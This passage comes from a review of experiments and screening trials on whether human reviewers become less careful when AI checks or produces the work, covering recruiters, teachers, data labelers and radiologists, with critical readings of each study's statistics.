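The result could also be explained without any change in motivation. In the first three blocks, people working alone had 72 defects to find, while those checking after the robot had none left to find because it had marked them all. When the first unmarked defect appeared, the people checking after the robot had been searching for about an hour without finding anything themselves. The low-prevalence effect would lead them to miss more defects even if they were trying as hard as ever. To separate the explanations, the researchers could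 have shown a third group the same marked boards and told them that the marks came from an unreliable robot.

The result is also statistically fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On average, one group missed about one more defect than the other in a test with five chances to miss.

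### A better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment with people who review for a living, to accompany the model of the recruiter who stops examining candidates as the AI improves. It varied how good the AI was, whereas the circuit-board experiment varied whether the robot was present.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adults who had taken a math test, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

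Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a "perfect" one that simply gave the right answer. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment with about 400 software engineers. The 85% AI was the best entry, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters read a description of their AI's accuracy and practiced with it on eight applications, learning after each whether they had been right. They then reviewed 32 more applications without feedback. The results below cover only those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

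| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. These recruiters didn't click on significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have thought for longer about much the same information.

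The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that they did better is based on a second measure, which also included their confidence in each decision. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 on this ten-point scale, compared with 7.2 for those with the better AI. The p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls.

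Recruiters with the better AI spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although Dell'Acqua describes them as "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the weaker AI (75%) took much longer, as the table shows. Dell'Acqua's model does not predict this, because it implies that recruiters with no AI should have worked hardest. The pattern looks more like the results of Williams and Karau's experiments, in which people tried harder because they expected a partner to do badly. Perhaps the weaker AI made recruiters feel needed.

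The experiment can't show whether beliefs alone change effort, because the recruiters' beliefs and the AI's actual errors changed together. The difference in what recruiters experienced was small, though. Over eight practice applications, a recruiter would on average see the weaker AI make two mistakes and the better AI slightly more than one. The descriptions of the AI may have had more effect. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they differed in several ways besides the percentage. The better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect and that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He proposes mixing the phrases to see which ones matter. That would also be an easy way to test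 whether beliefs alone change effort, since the AI could stay the same throughout.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came from experienced recruiters. Their accuracy rose more than that of less experienced recruiters, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This supports part of Dell'Acqua's model, which predicts such selective neglect. But the same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so they were not simply leaving the decision to the AI.

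### Whether the recruiters should have been there

Collins objects, more basically, that the employer would have made better decisions by using the better AI without the recruiters. That AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, while recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. Recruiters neither improved nor reduced the accuracy of the weaker AI.

The figures in the table show roughly what went wrong. Out of 100 applications, the better AI would get 15 wrong, and recruiters overruled it on about 26. To get 74 decisions right, they must have fixed about 8 of its mistakes and reversed about 18 of its correct recommendations. These numbers are only approximate, because the same arithmetic for the weaker AI implies that recruiters fixed nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided. Even recruiters whose AI was practically perfect,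 and who had read that it was, overruled it 15% of the time and were almost always wrong to do so.

So the recruiters with the better AI were, if anything, too vigilant. More effort would have helped only if it had improved their judgment about when to overrule the AI.

Collins concludes that people should not do simple prediction tasks like this one, and for this task he is surely right. It is harder to justify removing a moderator or a radiologist, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Dell'Acqua had a test score for every candidate and could calculate the AI's accuracy, which most employers cannot do. The algorithms and the applications also drew on the same survey, so recruiters had little chance to notice anything the AI had no access to. Outside the experiment, as Dell'Acqua notes, applicants tailor their résumés to get past software, and a person may spot a trick that an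 algorithm rewards. An AI that is more accurate overall than its reviewer may also still make the few errors that matter most.

### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew they were working with an AI, and only its quality differed. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead kept the mistake the same and changed who had supposedly made it.

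In an online experiment, 1,339 working teachers in Greece each saw a student's answers in their own subject, with a score of 5 out of 10 that was randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI grading system. The score was always wrong. It was either too harsh, because the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the student had only one right and deserved a 2. A list next to the exercise showed which answers were correct. The teachers then gave their own grade.

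When the harsh score came from a colleague, teachers corrected slightly more than half of its three-point error, leaving their grades 1.4 points from the correct one on average. When it came from an AI, they corrected slightly less than half. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the remaining gap by 0.3 points, or 22% (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5 points). With the lenient score, the label made no detectable difference.

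Since the list showed teachers the right answer, the experiment mostly measured whether they would overturn a grade when the evidence against it was in front of them, rather than how well they could find errors. In signal detection terms, the AI label probably affected their criterion more than their sensitivity, although some teachers may not have read the list.

Goulas and colleagues think that harshness made the AI seem competent. After grading, teachers rated the ability, fairness and other qualities of whoever had set the original score. Statistically, the ratings of ability account for about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh case. But teachers gave these ratings after making their decision, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. It is also odd to say that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent, since they rated it as less able than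 the human colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the score was harsh.

Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, described this gap between attitude and behavior in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Among data labelers, however, Beck and colleagues found that skeptics of AI caught more of its errors. The two findings are compatible because Beck and colleagues compared skeptical people with enthusiastic ones, while the Greek experiment compared responses to an AI with responses to a colleague. A group can distrust AI on average and still defer to it, even if its most distrustful members defer least. Either way, surveying reviewers about their trust in AI is a poor substitute for observing how they handle its mistakes.

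Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In the experiment, the label had a clear effect in each of these groups and no clear effect among older or less confident teachers. However, Goulas and colleagues urge caution about the differences between groups, because some of the estimates overlap. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both.

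### No job at stake

None of these experiments tests fear of replacement. The students searched images for an hour to earn €20, so they had no job that a robot could take. The recruiters were closer to real reviewers, but each had a contract for about one hour, and Dell'Acqua neither told them that the AI might replace them nor asked whether they expected it to. The teachers were answering a survey, for which the researchers gave €0.50 to charity. The experiments also don't test reviewers' belief that their work is ignored. In Berlin, any target a second inspector found counted toward the team's result, and no supervisor overturned a recruiter's or a teacher's decision.

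The experiments varied whether a partner was present, how reliable it was, whether its results were visible, or who it was. Each of these changes could affect participants' belief that their check adds nothing, but the researchers generally assumed this effect rather than measuring it. Dell'Acqua came closest to measuring the belief by asking recruiters in a survey whether they thought they could improve on the AI's scores, but did not use the answers to explain how hard the recruiters worked.

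The Berlin experiments had only 20 people in each group, so their negative results don't rule out small or moderate effects. With groups of that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The blinded inspectors could have made slightly less effort without Cymek detecting it.

The participants may have kept working because they were in a laboratory and knew that someone was studying them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot experiment and wants to test skilled workers in real workplaces. In the simulated control room, expecting individual feedback was enough to keep people checking, so reviewers who expect nobody to look at their work could ease off more than these students did.

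## Experiments that change what workers believe about their work and their job

The experiments with partners, robots and recommendations changed the situation in which people worked. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed what they told people about it: what would happen to the results, who would judge them, who had produced the material, or whether the job would last. These experiments come closer to testing the effect of a belief by itself. However, few of the participants were reviewing anything, so most of the results are about effort in general rather than missed errors.

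### Labels that nobody would keep

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Their job was to click on the center of every cell in medical images, each of which contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

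One group learned from a training video that they would be marking tumor cells to help cancer researchers. A second group saw a version that called the cells "objects of interest" and gave no purpose. A third group saw the second version and also read that the employer was only testing its system, would discard their labels, and would pay them anyway. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each further one, to a minimum of 2 cents. They could stop after any image.

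| | Heard that labels would help cancer research | Heard no purpose | Heard that labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Images per person who labeled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells found (click within 5 pixels of the center) | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked precisely (click within 2 pixels) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

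People who expected the employer to discard their labels did about as much work as people who were told nothing about its purpose, but did it less accurately. The table gives each worker equal weight. When Chandler and Kapelner gave each image equal weight instead, the gap in precise marking grew from about 4 percentage points to 7, so people who labeled many images probably account for much of it. Precise marking depends partly on steady clicking, and the looser measure is closer to detection. On the looser measure, the share of cells missed rose from 9.6% to 11.7%, an increase of about a fifth.

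Quantity did not fall because workers still earned money for every image. Accuracy earned them nothing extra, and Chandler and Kapelner point out that people who know nobody will check their labels have no incentive to place them carefully. Similarly, a moderator whose supervisor overturns every objection could keep clearing the queue at the usual pace while missing more, and an employer who counted only completed items would see no change.

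The discard message told workers both that their labels were useless and that nobody would check them. To separate the two, the researchers could have told another group that the employer would grade their accuracy and then throw the labels away. The missing check may have mattered more. The discard group rated the task about as meaningful (3.4 out of 5) as the group given no purpose did (3.5). In the simulated control room, people kept making checks that a partner duplicated if they expected feedback on their own performance. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because they come only from workers who finished the task and answered the survey, and those most discouraged by the message may have left before then.

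If so, the experiment may also understate the harm to accuracy. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the people who left would have been much less careful than those who stayed. The quiz that everyone had to pass before starting may also have led to an underestimate. One of its correct answers was that the employer might reject inaccurate work, so some people in the discard group may have doubted that accuracy no longer mattered.

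Workers who were told that their labeling was for cancer research labeled more images than workers who were told no purpose, but they were not clearly more accurate. Only the American workers showed a hint of better precision, about 4 percentage points. Telling reviewers that their work is important might therefore lead them to review more items without catching more errors in each.

Chandler and Kapelner's experiment built on *Man's Search for Meaning*, in which Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) had undergraduates assemble Lego models or search sheets of random letters for consecutive pairs. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people find work meaningful only if someone recognizes it and it has a purpose. Chandler and Kapelner considered the earlier results ambiguous on whether destroying people's work reduces how much they do. They added a measure of quality, without which they would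 have found almost no effect of the discard message.

### When an AI judges the work

Careful work can also seem wasted if the person or system judging it cannot tell good work from bad. This matters for reviewers whose employers use AI to audit their decisions.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate the message, and others that an AI would. Separately, they offered some volunteers a bonus based on the evaluation, worth up to $1, with another $10 for the 20 best messages. They recorded how long each volunteer spent writing without telling them.

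Volunteers with a human judge and no bonus wrote for just under five minutes on average. With a bonus, those judged by AI wrote for 23 seconds less than those judged by people, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Without a bonus, the difference was 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

The effect was clearer among volunteers who cared less about the cause. Before the task, Abel and colleagues asked everyone how much priority the government should give to food shortages. Among people below the median on this question, an AI judge reduced writing time by 36 seconds without a bonus and 40 seconds with one, or roughly 11 to 14%. Among people above the median, the AI judge made no detectable difference to writing time. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so it is more credible than a subgroup result found by searching the data.

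The bonus made people write for longer, but it did not make the less committed volunteers less sensitive to who was judging them. They probably doubted that the AI would recognize a good message, which would weaken the incentive to write one. On a ten-point scale, volunteers rated the AI about one point lower than people at identifying effective messages. But when Abel and colleagues controlled for these doubts, the judge's effect on writing time shrank by only a quarter, so something else must also have discouraged people.

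The committed volunteers had similar doubts about the AI's judgment but worked just as hard. The collective effort model would explain this by the value they placed on the outcome, because they wanted the food bank to get its donations whoever was grading the messages. The finding also means that an employer who asked reviewers whether they trust the system that audits them could not predict from their answers which ones will ease off.

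Reassurance about the AI did not help. Abel and colleagues truthfully told some of the unpaid volunteers that the AI would consider how sympathetic, relatable and emotionally powerful a message was. These volunteers came to believe that the AI valued emotional language, but they did not think it was a better judge, and they did not write for longer.

The lost time probably did little harm to quality in this task. Writing for an extra 162 seconds was associated with an improvement of only 0.08 standard deviations in other people's ratings of the message. Among less committed volunteers without a bonus, those with an AI judge scored 3.5 points lower out of 100, and the effects on quality elsewhere were small or absent. Lost time may do more harm when people check for errors, since a reviewer who stops halfway through a document will miss any errors in the second half.

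*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite, because its participants produced more when an AI was the judge. The researchers had 208 people write captions for 20 photographs and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions. A caption earned $1 if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

| | Human judge | AI judge |
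|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People with an AI judge wrote longer captions in less time. They also pasted in text almost twice as often, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help such as ChatGPT. Pasting explains the time saved but not the extra length.

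Whether the captions written for the AI judge were worse is debatable. ChatGPT graded them lower, but the graduate students graded them slightly higher. The conclusion that quality fell depends on comparing captions of the same length, in which case both kinds of grader preferred the captions written for a human judge, by 0.12 to 0.2 standard deviations. This adjustment is questionable because the choice of judge itself changed the length, and graders liked longer captions, perhaps because they contained more detail. An employer who wanted good captions of any length would have had no clear reason to avoid the AI judge. The tests of the unadjusted grades also appear to treat each person's 20 captions as if 20 different people had written them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

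The increase in pasting is more worrying for review. Reviewers who expect only a machine to check their work may feel freer to have an AI do it. The employer would then be paying for a human check but getting one from a second AI, which may miss the same errors as the first.

### When an AI produced the work

Of all these experiments, the one in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) has the task most like a reviewer's. The researchers asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half believed that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half believed that AI software had. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own.

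About 26% of all participants did so. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 13%. Most of the effect came from the Netherlands, where the share fell by over 4 points. In the United States it fell by less than 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. The two countries did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the Dutch responded more strongly. The label also made people find the task slightly less meaningful, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

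Participants thought the slogans were worse when they believed an AI had written them, and they had less confidence in the AI's ability to write a good one. It is therefore unlikely that they held back because they thought the AI had already done the job well enough. The earlier experiments with weak partners suggest that they should have tried harder to compensate, at least if they cared about the campaign. Nikolova and colleagues suggest instead that people may feel less connected to a project's purpose, or feel that their own creativity counts for less, once a machine has done the creative part.

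An experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) had a contrary result. People read a short story written by ChatGPT, which some of them believed a human had written. They could then transcribe text in order to read the ending, and those who knew an AI had written the story transcribed 19% more words. Only people who chose to continue did the transcription, so the result may partly depend on who stayed. Copying text is also a different kind of effort from volunteering an idea.

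Neither experiment measured how carefully people examined the AI's work. A slogan has no hidden error to find, and a person could rate three slogans carefully and still decline to write a fourth. In a reviewer's job, the closest equivalent to writing that fourth slogan is probably optional work, such as explaining an unusual case in a note or suggesting a better rule. An AI label might reduce these contributions without changing how well reviewers detect errors.

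### The threat of a layoff

*Safety and Insecurity* (Probst, 2004) describes a 2002 laboratory experiment that simulated a workplace and compared people facing possible layoffs with people whose positions were secure. Those under threat broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work. They seem to have concentrated on production instead, presumably to keep their jobs.

*Productivity, counterproductive and creativity* (Probst, Stewart and colleagues, 2007) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 104 students, whose average age was 30. The threat of layoffs raised their productivity but made them worse at solving problems creatively. A reviewer who responded the same way would clear more items but follow the checking procedure less closely and handle unusual cases less well.

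Both results support the economic prediction that people whose jobs are threatened put their effort into whatever they think will save them. Probst's survey of 136 factory workers also fits this prediction. Job insecurity was associated with poorer compliance with safety rules mainly among workers who thought the company cared little about safety. If a company ranked its moderators by how many seeded errors they caught, fear of losing their jobs might even make them more careful.

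The extra output seems unlikely to last in a real job. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* notes that most studies, largely based on surveys, link insecurity to worse performance, and the psychologist Hans De Witte told Fortune (2026) that the idea of fearful employees working harder is "dangerous". Students in a simulated company face the threat for a few hours at most and lose little if it comes true. They also have no time to look for another job, which a worried moderator would do.

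Layoffs can affect workers whose own jobs are safe. In a field experiment reported in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2017), some workers lost their jobs and the rest carried on as before. The remaining workers' output fell by 12%. The researchers treat the layoffs as unfair behavior by the employer, and resentment would explain the fall even if no one feared being next. So if moderators do worse after their company dismisses some of its contractors, that alone doesn't show that they expect AI to replace them.

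### Competing with a robot for pay

A machine can threaten a worker's income without taking the whole job. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) compares two laboratory experiments with 60 participants each, one of which Kshirsagar and colleagues first reported in 2019. Each participant worked beside a robot arm for ten two-minute rounds, and both counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of letters. In each round the participant could win a prize between 10 cents and $3.90.

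In the 2019 experiment, the robot competed with the person. If *h* is the person's score and *r* is the robot's, the chance of winning the prize was

(*h* − *r* + 50) / 100.

In the newer experiment, the robot's score helped the person, and the chance was

(*h* + *r*) / 100.

A worker who gets 20 answers right has a 60% chance of the prize in the competitive version if the robot scores 10, but only a 40% chance if it scores 30. In the cooperative version, the chances are 30% and 50%. Under either rule, however good the robot is, one more correct answer raises the chance by exactly one percentage point. A worker who responded only to this reward for extra effort would therefore ignore the robot.

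People did respond somewhat to the robot's score. In the competitive version, each extra point for the robot lowered the person's score by 0.043 points on average. In the cooperative version, it raised the person's score by 0.023 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance, but Dreyfuss and colleagues ran the experiments separately and did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

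The proposed explanation for this result is that people dislike disappointment. Someone who expects to win feels a loss more sharply than someone who expects to lose, and so has more reason to work to avoid it. A strong competitor lowers expectations, so losing hurts less and there is less reason to try. When a strong robot instead improves the odds of winning, expectations rise and losing hurts more.

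The effect is tiny. When the robot scored 10 points more, the person scored less than half a point lower. But people hardly responded to money in this task either. Raising the prize by a dollar increased scores by only about a third of a point. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that a strong robot might have a larger effect in jobs where people respond more to pay.

People also felt less competent the better the robot did, and this effect was over three times as large when they were competing with it. They liked a strong robot less when it was a competitor and more when it was helping them. Labelers who are paid per item and watch an AI take items from their queue are in a situation similar to the competitive version. If they were instead paid a share of the team's total output, a better AI would raise their income, and this evidence suggests it would discourage them less. But this arrangement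 also encourages free riding, which was not possible in the experiment because the robot's score did not depend on the person.

### Which beliefs have evidence on missed errors

The experiments match the three forms of perceived redundancy only loosely.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Closest belief | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler and Kapelner | Whether the employer would keep the labels | The work is ignored | Images labeled, share of cells found |
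| Abel and colleagues | Whether people or an AI judged the message | The work is ignored, in that the judge may not recognize quality | Writing time, ratings by readers |
| Almog and colleagues | Whether a person or an AI judged the captions | The same | Length, time, pasting, grades |
| Nikolova and colleagues | Whether a person or an AI had written the slogans | The check adds nothing, in that human input may seem unneeded | Voluntary slogans |
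| Layoff experiments of 2002 and 2007 | Whether layoffs threatened participants | Fear of replacement, though not by AI | Output, quality, rule-breaking, creativity |
| Dreyfuss and colleagues | How well a robot did, and whether that hurt or helped pay | Fear of replacement, in that a machine reduces income | Correct answers |

Only Chandler and Kapelner counted how many targets people missed, so the most direct evidence here concerns the belief that the work is ignored, though the same message also told people that nobody would check their work. The simulated control room provides the better evidence on how detection changes when people believe their check adds nothing. However, people there had reason to think their check was unnecessary because a crewmate was also making it, not because the system was nearly always right.

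The evidence is weakest for fear of replacement. The lower quality of work in the 2002 experiment suggests that frightened reviewers would miss more errors. But lower-quality work doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors, and the threat of a layoff differs from the prospect of losing one's job to the system one is checking. A reviewer who fears the AI also has a reason to look for errors that a worker facing an ordinary layoff lacks, because each error found is an argument for keeping a person in the job.

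Even the labeling experiment only partly resembles the review of AI output. Its workers had 90 plain targets in every image, while a reviewer may see hundreds of correct items between errors. They also started with unlabeled images, so they had no AI suggestions to defer to. The quality measures leave out clicks in the wrong place, so it is impossible to tell whether the discouraged workers became less able to spot cells or just less willing to mark doubtful ones.

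If the discard message raised misses by the same fifth, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would leave 120 errors instead of 100, still far fewer than the 300 left by the reviewer who approves half the items unread. But most of the people who labeled cells worked for less than an hour, for an employer they would never deal with again. The effect may be larger for moderators who have watched supervisors overturn their objections for a year, because they have had much longer to decide whether their work matters.

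## Trials and reader studies in radiology

Radiologists check images for a living, and a patient's later health often shows whether they missed something, so studies of radiologists provide better evidence than most laboratory experiments, which use students and online workers. These studies can also be much larger. Two screening studies of AI included more than 560,000 women in total. But nearly all of this research changed what radiologists saw on the screen, and very little of it measured how valuable they thought their own readings were.

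### What the AI's role implies about the radiologist

Where two radiologists read every mammogram, AI can join them in three ways, and each gives a radiologist different grounds for feeling needed.

AI can act as a second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, the software examined the mammograms separately and radiologists could not see its results. Their position was much like that of Cymek's blinded inspectors, who did not ease off. However, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did the AI by itself. Radiologists who know this have some reason to think their own check adds nothing.

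In *triage*, the AI sorts scans before anyone reads them. It may label a scan "normal", which suggests there is little to find. It may also determine how many people read the scan. If only one radiologist reads a low-scoring scan, that person is less likely to have a cancer to find but has no colleague to catch one they miss.

With a *safety net*, the radiologist reads the scan first, and an alert appears only if they call it normal and the AI rates it as highly suspicious. The radiologist has no early suggestion to copy and still makes the final decision. But a radiologist who expects the software to catch misses may search less thoroughly on the first read.

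These are guesses about what a sensible radiologist would conclude from each arrangement. The studies measured decisions, reading times and eye movements.

### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists some false advice. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale while seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. Radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience dropped from 82% to 45.5%. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no readings without AI for comparison, so these gaps combine the help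 from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

Another experiment from the same period did include readings without AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the latest analysis of it. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 AI. They read beforehand that the AI had matched or beaten specialists, and its predictions were in fact more accurate than those of 78% of the participating radiologists.

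The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study took about 4% longer with the AI, or roughly seven seconds on an average case of 2.8 minutes, whereas they should have sped up if having a better partner made them relax. They were no more accurate on average. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. So extra effort would not have fixed the main problem. Radiologists may still have approved some cases quickly and deliberated longer over doubtful ones, which the average time would not show.

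A 2026 experiment in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, comes closer to separating bad judgment from lack of effort. Six breast radiologists rated 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the altered rating appeared first, radiologists followed it 36% of the time. When it appeared only after they had given their own rating, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 34% of the time. Those who switched had already examined the image and rated it correctly, so a failure to examine it can't explain their errors.

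Both figures fell to about 17% when heat maps showed the radiologists which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The heat maps came in the last condition, so practice may account for part of the improvement. With only six radiologists, the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can reveal a loss of attention by readers that does not show in their decisions or total reading times. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked areas on the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

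The readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, equivalent to four or five more missed cancers. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

That is possible, but a 6% change in eye movements seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The other result suggests that readers used a stricter criterion for flagging a scan. Among healthy women whose scans the AI had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI, increasing specificity from 21% to 39%. They therefore flagged fewer scans both with and without cancer. Perhaps a missing mark or a low suspicion score reassured them, which could happen even after a thorough search.

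AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more. Readers may have relaxed when they saw no marks, or simply had less to examine.

An earlier eye-tracking study from the Netherlands was more favorable to AI. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists examined mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and looked longer at the lesions, with no evidence of a change in reading time. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent less time looking at the rest of the breast.

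The two studies are consistent with each other. If the AI draws readers' eyes toward its marks, they will do better when the mark is on the cancer and worse when the cancer is somewhere else.

Cancer was more common in all of these mammogram experiments than it is in screening. Two-thirds of the scans in the British experiment showed cancer, so readers had good reason to search. In practice, cancer would still be rare after triage. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculated that removing half the scans from a typical North American screening population would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

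### Screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study observed ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labeled 57% of scans normal and provided a safety net. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan.

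When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They recalled almost the same share of women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without). Both comparisons include a statistical adjustment because some radiologists preferred to read the normal-labeled scans in the AI viewer and then switch to other software for the rest.

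Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labeled normal, 30 seconds on those with no label and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. Obviously healthy scans are quick to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings without the AI, so it is unclear whether the label made radiologists read faster. A small study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, timed readings with and without AI. AI saved 18 seconds on scans without cancer and 11 seconds on scans with it, so the software may account for at least some of the faster reading.

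The published counts allow a rough check of whether the German radiologists still looked properly at scans labeled normal, because the software had also scored the scans in the comparison group.

| Scans that the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed as possibly suspicious | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
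| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists were just as willing to question a scan that the AI rated normal when they read with the AI as when they read without it, which is evidence against rubber-stamping. They found fewer cancers among these scans when they used the AI, as less careful reading would produce, but the numbers are tiny (20 with the AI and 25 without) and the difference is borderline significant. The comparison is also unadjusted. A radiologist could see the AI's label in the worklist and open a doubtful scan in the viewer without AI, and any cancer in it would then count toward the group read without AI.

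Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, whereas the safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers they had initially passed over.

The same counts show why a radiologist might doubt the value of checking a normal-labeled scan. In the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,745 of these scans and one for every 64 of the others. At the average reading times, one radiologist would work about 84 hours per cancer found in normal-labeled scans and 71 minutes per cancer found in the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-labeled scans, the program would have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, instead of 17.6% more, and recalled 15% fewer women.

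This calculation leaves out cancers that everyone missed. Those turn up later as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The 2025 results came too early to include them.

### Screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial assigned women at random and has results for interval cancers. Lund University explains that the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and that the software also marked suspicious findings for them. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

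*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% less reading. The reduction comes almost entirely from dropping the second reading. If 90% of scans have one reader and 10% have two, for example, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200. The 44% figure therefore doesn't measure how long or how carefully each radiologist looked.

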